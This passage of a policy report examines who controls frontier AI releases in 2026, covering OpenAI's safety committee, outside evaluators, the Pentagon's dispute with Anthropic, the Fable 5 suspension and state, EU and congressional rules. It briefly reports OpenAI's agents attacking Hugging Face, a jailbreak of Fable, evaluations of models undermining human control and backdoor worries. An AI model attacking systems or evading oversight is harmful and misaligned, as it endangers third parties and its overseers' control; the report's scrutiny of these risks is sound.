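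The foundation owns only about a quarter of the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but it holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) also requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but isn't one of its directors.

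| Body | Can it stop a release? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not directly | Replace the directors it appointed |
| OpenAI foundation's board | Yes, through its safety committee | Remove company directors; block a sale of the company or a change to its mission |
| The foundation's safety committee | Yes | Require other safeguards |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Not under the restructuring agreements | Receive notice of major changes; California can take disputes to court |

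OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, and must warn the state of any material change to the committee's authority. Its senior staff must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. These conditions protect the people who can block a decision, but don't give the state the power to block one itself.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2025 that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said that nobody had resisted. But the public doesn't know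 which models these were or what worried the committee, so it can't judge whether the delays dealt with a serious risk of misuse or a minor problem.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company properly. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff for this work. Nearly all of them also have divided loyalties, because they run the business they are supposed to supervise. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The agreement required at least two independent directors who do not sit on both boards, and OpenAI appointed the second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

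### Outside evaluators and the three dismissals

One reason to give outsiders access is that a committee can only stop dangers it knows about. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four. Apollo is sending six people for four months, mainly to find out whether models try to undermine human control, which concerns misalignment more than misuse.

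Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI still makes the release decisions, but it has made one useful concession. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can tell how much to trust a reassuring report.

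The pilot came five weeks after a dispute about how employees talk to evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

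The three researchers give a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

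OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers' worry that colleagues will now speak less freely applies in either case, because an employee who doesn't know what the company allows them to share has a good reason to say less to an evaluator.

### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic turned the statements with the broadest support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. In tests, the experimental model showed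 less social bias than one trained on the staff's version and was about as capable. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, had a small lasting effect. Anthropic later added a principle about respect for people with disabilities to the constitution of the models it sells.

OpenAI's democratic inputs programme began the same year. The company gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways to consult the public about how AI should behave, and said from the start that the results would not bind it. It then set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people from several countries to rate possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their preferences with its written rules for how models should behave, and changed some of the rules.

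The largest exercise was a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov conducted for Anthropic (2026) in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government with these decisions. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%.

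### How much authority the public received

The Democracy Levels scale measures how far an organisation has handed a decision over to a democratic process. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) defines six levels. The middle column of the table applies them to the release of a model, using an invented panel of citizens chosen by lottery.

| Level | Who would decide on a release | Real example, on any subject |
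|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | Withholding Mythos Preview |
| 1 | The company, after it has chosen to ask the panel for advice | Collective Constitutional AI |
| 2 | The panel, unless the company uses a preset procedure to change or veto the result | None of these experiments |
| 3 | The panel, with no company veto | None of these experiments |
| 4 | The panel, which the company must call whenever a preset condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
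| 5 | A system of public bodies that check one another and decide when a panel should meet | None of these experiments |

Ovadya and colleagues wrote that Collective Constitutional AI was "arguably" a move from Level 0 to Level 1. They did not rate OpenAI's grants, but by their definitions the grants, the 2025 exercise and Anthropic's survey reach Level 1 at most, because the company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. In these exercises, the companies asked people how a chatbot should talk about sensitive subjects, but did not ask about release decisions, such as whether to sell a model that can break into computers.

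Meta's Oversight Board shows that a technology company can choose to give up a decision. The board rules on whether Facebook and Instagram should take down particular posts, and Meta has committed to obeying its rulings. Ovadya and colleagues rate the board's authority over these decisions at Level 4, within a "very small remit". They rate its advice on wider policy at only Level 1, and how well its members represent the public at below Level 1.

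The public can have control even when the score is low. The scale measures decisions by processes such as citizens' panels, and a regulator can count as one more authority acting alone. An agency with a mandate from an elected legislature, open hearings and the power to refuse a release could therefore score 0 and still meet the four conditions for democratic control. The distinction makes little difference for AI companies so far, because their experiments do badly on both the scale and the four conditions.

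### The case for leaving it to the company

Defenders of company discretion can point to how quickly Anthropic acted. Its partners had searched for flaws for several weeks before most people knew the model existed. A long public debate about who should get access first would have used up much of that head start.

The company also had more information than anyone else, including the full test results and the details of the unrepaired flaws. It could also make a choice that politicians might not have liked. Just Security describes an administration preoccupied with beating China and openly at odds with Anthropic. If the government had fully controlled deployment in April 2026, it might have pushed for a quick release or used the model's access list to reward its friends.

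These are good arguments for letting a company hold a model back without asking permission. They are much weaker arguments for letting it release one without permission, because a company can release a wrongly withheld model later but can't withdraw published weights. Companies also face financial pressure to release models. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and delaying a model is expensive for a business that needs to impress investors.

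Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now argues that it should have complete discretion over deployment. Anthropic has proposed that governments should be able to block or recall dangerous deployments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that test models before deployment, and for government action to help pace development. Its list of aims doesn't include giving the public the power to refuse a release, so "democratic governance" seems to mean more public scrutiny of decisions that OpenAI would often still make.

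### Citizens' panels with binding powers

Ovadya and colleagues think companies could go further and bind themselves to a panel's decisions. At Level 4, for example, a company would have to convene a panel every year, or whenever it planned to deploy a newly trained model. A panel could not have examined Mythos Preview's unrepaired flaws in a few weeks, but it could have set the rules for access a year earlier. It might have put hospitals and water companies in the first group instead of the second, or let anyone refused access appeal to somebody outside Anthropic.

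Such a panel would need time, expert advice and protection from lobbying. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving people too much responsibility at once can backfire. They also leave open which population the panel should represent. A panel of Americans would have an obvious mandate to regulate an American company, but a flaw in an operating system also endangers people in other countries, whom the panel would not represent.

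OpenAI's restructuring suggests one way to make a company keep its word. The safety committee's approval right rests on a contract, and OpenAI promised California, in an agreement that a court can enforce, that the committee would have this right. A company could give a citizens' panel the same right by the same means. Such an agreement would bind only the company that signed it, though, and a developer that intended to publish its weights whatever the public thought would have no reason to sign.

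## Control by the US president and agencies in 2026

The US government can overrule an AI company that has signed no agreement, and it did so several times in 2026. President Trump was elected and his appointees made most of these decisions, so the decisions are a good test of whether control by an elected government is democratic. The first clash was over limits that a company had placed on the government.

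### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed many military uses but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

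Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing law. He also thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons on its own. His objection to surveillance is about misuse by a state, while his objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about accidents. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

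On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

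Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

Hegseth had a point, since nobody elected Amodei and few people would want a supplier to have a veto over a battle. But surveillance of Americans is different from a battle, and it would affect the public Hegseth was speaking for. Hegseth had set the rule that AI contracts must allow any lawful use in a January memo, and Congress had not voted on it.

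### Two laws and two courts

The department based its action on two laws. The first, passed after Congress became worried in 2010 about hidden malicious code, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems that an adversary might sabotage. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can challenge an action under that law only in a different court, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

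Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, made the security case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that the model was a "black box" that could hide backdoors, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He later added that Anthropic had suggested the department could phone it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which would be a serious problem for a commander under fire.

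The claim about sabotage was much weaker. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has deployed it. The department also tests each new model before using it. By the summer the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and were relying on a lack of trust in the company.

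Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court in March and struck them down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond first, and broken the law on supply chain risks. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. MeriTalk points out that her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

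In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to see further use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

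The rulings apply different laws, so they don't formally contradict each other, but the judges clearly disagreed about how far to trust the department's judgement. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

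Opinion outside the courts did not divide neatly by party. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free speech group, filed a brief for Anthropic with the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the opposing view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer agrees with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

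### The executive order of 2 June

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, prompted a separate effort to control AI. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking skills. A model that scored above a certain level would become a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agencies also had to write a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to such a model.

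The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It invoked no statute, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without one. Only one of the order's measures was aimed directly at people who misuse AI. That measure directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting those who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

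AI companies had considerable influence over the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed the government 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14. Trump withdrew that draft because he feared it would hold back American companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, an investor who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the period was 30 days.

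Just Security notes that the order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. It promised no role to hospitals and banks, which would suffer from attacks. The order did not define the "trusted partners" who would get a model after the government, or set a date by which everyone else would get it. The public could read the order but not the tests. Because the order compelled nobody to do anything, companies had little in it to challenge in court.

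### The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did compel a company when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a smaller group. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

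The Commerce Department issued the order, though the June executive order had given it only a consultative role in designing the tests. The department relied on export control law, which normally limits what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that a ban on foreigners would do so.

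Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed the government was worried that a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, might let people use the model for hacking. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

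If that is right, this jailbreak added hardly anything to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. An official told Axios that the government had earlier asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger. These statements suggest that the government had a broader worry about what Fable could do, which Anthropic didn't address by replying about one jailbreak.

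The government did not consult the public, and the warning about the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic also had poor options for a legal challenge, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional. Anthropic complied, objected in public and negotiated.

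The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised at the same time to give federal agencies its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

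Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That standard is vague and could mean better protection against hackers or a more obedient company. Early testing may well be a good idea, but Anthropic agreed to it after the government had kept the company's best public model offline for more than two weeks, so it is hard to call the agreement voluntary.

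### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, without a government order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release, and Sam Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

OpenAI cited a request rather than a legal order, so there was no formal decision that anyone could appeal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may have agreed anyway, since it supports more government testing, but it decided while Fable was still offline, when refusing must have looked risky.

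Critics on the right also objected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as, in effect, involuntary licensing with requirements that nobody knew, including the administration. When requirements are unknown, companies can't prepare to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the White House refused to publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could abuse secret rules. For example, the government could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that anything like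 them has happened. Publishing the list of partners and the criteria would let people check for such abuse.

Parts of the framework should probably stay secret. Test questions become less useful once developers can train models on them, and a description of a model's most dangerous skills could help attackers. These reasons don't explain why the public can't know who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework.

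### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the administration presented another executive order and an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which contained four commitments but no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", which does not make it enforceable in court.

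A few days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, members adopted a charter that gives them until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. They also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control over models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

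Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is one of the vice chairs. His job includes building the system through which companies will warn the government about break-ins and jailbreaks. Such warnings could help stop misuse early, but Anthropic would have to report its failures to an official who has called it hostile and whose department it is fighting in court.

The task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

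| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Give a team of its own staff the job of checking how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

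The White House published these promises on X, so people can at least see which companies keep them. But the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the company. None of the promises lets an auditor or an official stop a release.

### Security or retaliation?

People disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it, while two of the three appeals judges found that the department had good enough security reasons. Similarly, in the dispute over Fable, critics asked whether the quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part, and the administration's allies denied that it had.

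The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence for the security explanation. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Defense Department and was not in a public fight with the president, yet the government held back its model too. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order, perhaps because Anthropic had already turned down a request, or because officials were harsher with a company they disliked. Officials may have had a real fear and also welcomed a chance to punish a critic.

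The public shouldn't have to guess at the government's motives. If the government had published a threshold in May and shown in June that Fable exceeded it, the government's feelings about Anthropic would have mattered much less. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes the related complaint that few clear rules limit the government's power to punish AI companies and that this puts free speech at risk.

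### Why an election is not enough

The table compares each step with the four conditions for democratic control.

| Step | Had the public authorised it? | Could outsiders judge it? | Could opponents contest it? | Could it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designations | Through two statutes, though a court found that Hegseth had broken one | Yes, once Anthropic had sued | Yes, in court afterwards | Yes, but only in government and military work |
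| June executive order | Only through the president's election | They could read the order but not the tests | Hardly | No |
| Directive on Fable and Mythos | Through export control law, in a new use | Mostly from Anthropic's account | With difficulty | Yes |
| Request over GPT-5.6 | Only through the president's election | Very little | No | In practice, yes |
| August framework | Only through the June order | No | No | Nobody outside can tell |
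| September accord and December deadlines | Only through the president's election | They can read the promises | No | No |

The government did best on the power to stop a deployment. It took a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, against the developer's wishes. No outsider could do that in April, when Anthropic was deciding about Mythos Preview. This is progress for anyone who thinks companies shouldn't decide alone how much risk other people must bear. The government did much worse on information and on the chance to object.

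Congress has never voted to give the president a general power to approve AI models, and winning an election doesn't confer one. Voters chose Trump in 2024, before any of the models at issue existed, and he had promised to repeal an earlier order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation. It would be odd to treat that result as a mandate for the White House to approve models one by one. Presidents do have to deal with problems that nobody mentioned during the campaign, but in the American system they are supposed to use powers that the constitution or Congress has given them.

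An election is also a poor way to correct a particular decision. Voters choose a president every four years based on the economy, immigration, wars and many other issues, so hardly anyone will vote on how officials handled GPT-5.6. Voters also couldn't judge that handling well, because the framework is secret. Trump is in his second term and can't run again, which weakens this check on him further.

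Elected officials can also misuse AI. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government used its power to try to remove the company's limit on mass surveillance. That limit had no public mandate either, and a company is poorly suited to protect civil liberties permanently. But if the government can punish any supplier that refuses, one of the few obstacles to such misuse is gone, at least until Congress or a court sets a limit.

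### Emergencies, secrecy and speed

The best defence of the government is that it faced an emergency. If a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, officials could not spend months on public hearings while people were using it. They also could not publish the jailbreak. Delay is most dangerous when the threat is real, and a mistaken suspension of a hosted model is easy to reverse, as Fable's return showed.

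American law lets the government act before a hearing when the matter is urgent, but it still requires a hearing afterwards. Lin's ruling gives the example of a suspected terrorist group, whose assets the government may freeze without warning because the group would otherwise move them. Without such urgency, the government must first notify the organisation, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The government had time to do this in Anthropic's case, because the two sides had been negotiating for months. It didn't need secrecy either, since it later filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

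Speed was easier to justify on 12 June, when the model was already in public use. Officials could have ordered the suspension at once and still given Anthropic written reasons within days, shown a judge any secret evidence in private, and set the order to expire on a fixed date unless they renewed it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Bills in Congress would write the approval process for frontier models into statute.

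Using emergency powers also requires officials who can judge the danger quickly. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. A small agency without experienced staff will depend more on what companies tell it, including about their competitors.

The emergency argument is weakest for the framework, because the agencies had two months to write it and it will apply to models that don't exist yet. Officials could have published its general rules in August without revealing any software flaws.

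## Laws, legislatures and courts

A legislature can supply most of what the White House left out of its framework, such as published rules, fixed deadlines and a right to appeal. By early December 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws for developers of frontier models, while Congress had several bills before it but had passed none. The laws and bills differ mainly in how much power they give public officials. Some only entitle officials to information from developers, others require someone to check that information, and a few let officials stop a release. Courts can also make a company pay for harm, though usually long after it has happened.

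### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them, and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

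SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. This excludes fake sexual images and ordinary fraud. The $893 million of AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came from more than 22,000 separate complaints, so even a total of several billion dollars wouldn't have counted.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. California's law probably relies more on publicity and on making companies' promises enforceable than on fines, since a developer that ignores its own published framework breaks the law. But this gives developers a reason to promise less. The OpenAI framework that California can enforce omits the company's promise to stop developing a Critical model.

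New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours will normally satisfy both laws. AI companies often complain that they will face a patchwork of conflicting state laws, but there is little conflict over reporting deadlines.

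Neither law lets an official refuse a release. In 2024 California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. Such a consensus is easier to reach because most leading companies had already written such frameworks.

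How much the public learns will depend on how officials carry out the laws. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized summary of incidents, so readers may learn how many serious incidents there were but not which companies had them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices to influence AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the report, is also a trustee of Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

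### Who checks what developers say

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor is asked to judge. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model's hacking skill once a year. If the auditor checks only whether the developer kept that promise, a test in January is enough for approval, even if the model became far more capable in June. An auditor who judges whether the framework is adequate can object that one test a year is too few.

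The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, required two kinds of check as introduced in July. Large developers would hire an outsider every year to check that they had followed their own frameworks. Very large ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a private "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Department would license these verifiers. They would have to disclose their funding, and could lose their licence if a model they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The threat of losing their licence would give them a reason to be strict that auditors usually lack when clients hire them and can drop them.

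It may be hard to find verifiers whom everyone trusts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long warned of AI catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint for federal rules, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government could simply test the models itself, which might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. That seems right if the government can hire the testers, though the cuts at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, give some reason to doubt that it can.

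### The EU's power to demand changes

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure and audits by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

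These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but kept the 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined $600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million penalty.

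The EU doesn't license models, since a developer can release one without the Commission's permission. Officials can intervene before a release if they already know about a danger. Otherwise, the model is released while they are still examining it, which is tolerable for a hosted model but much less so for open weights.

The Act does fairly well on the four conditions for democratic control. An elected parliament and the member states' governments passed it, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. It is weakest on information, because much of what developers report goes to the Commission and not to the public.

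### Three bills in Congress

No American statute gives an agency a general power to block the release of an AI model. In June 2026 the government had to adapt export control law to take two of Anthropic's models offline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create such a power. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and the regulator would have models evaluated and could block dangerous ones.

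| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
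| Rule for release | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Forbidden until the developer has approval | Model must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

The MONITOR Act, announced by Schiff (Targeted News Service), is the only one of the three bills that would create full licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

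The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in most other respects. Government staff would test models before internal use as well as before release. The earlier test matters for misuse by insiders, whom nobody outside the company can currently watch. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, although that is mainly a precaution against losing control of AI. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties, due process and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger".

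The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Open models trail closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, so they could catch up with the closed models of the day at least twice in that time. A shorter delay would give the agency less time to hire testers and write standards, so Congress could provide the agency with money and staff before passing the bill.

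A narrower bill from Rep. Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could stop a hosted model that criminals were already using, but it would do little to prevent a dangerous release.

### How the July bill defined acceptable risk

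Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but its July text shows how much can depend on a bill's definitions. Under that text, safeguards would have been good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each was. This definition would have written the Misuse-Use Tradeoff into law. The agency and the verifiers would have had to compare faster drug research with a small chance of mass death, and there is no agreed way to do that.

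The bill also set a baseline: information from a model would not count towards catastrophic risk if people could find it in similar form outside a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. The baseline sensibly left out AI sources. Otherwise, a developer could defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gave the same one, and the baseline would rise with every release.

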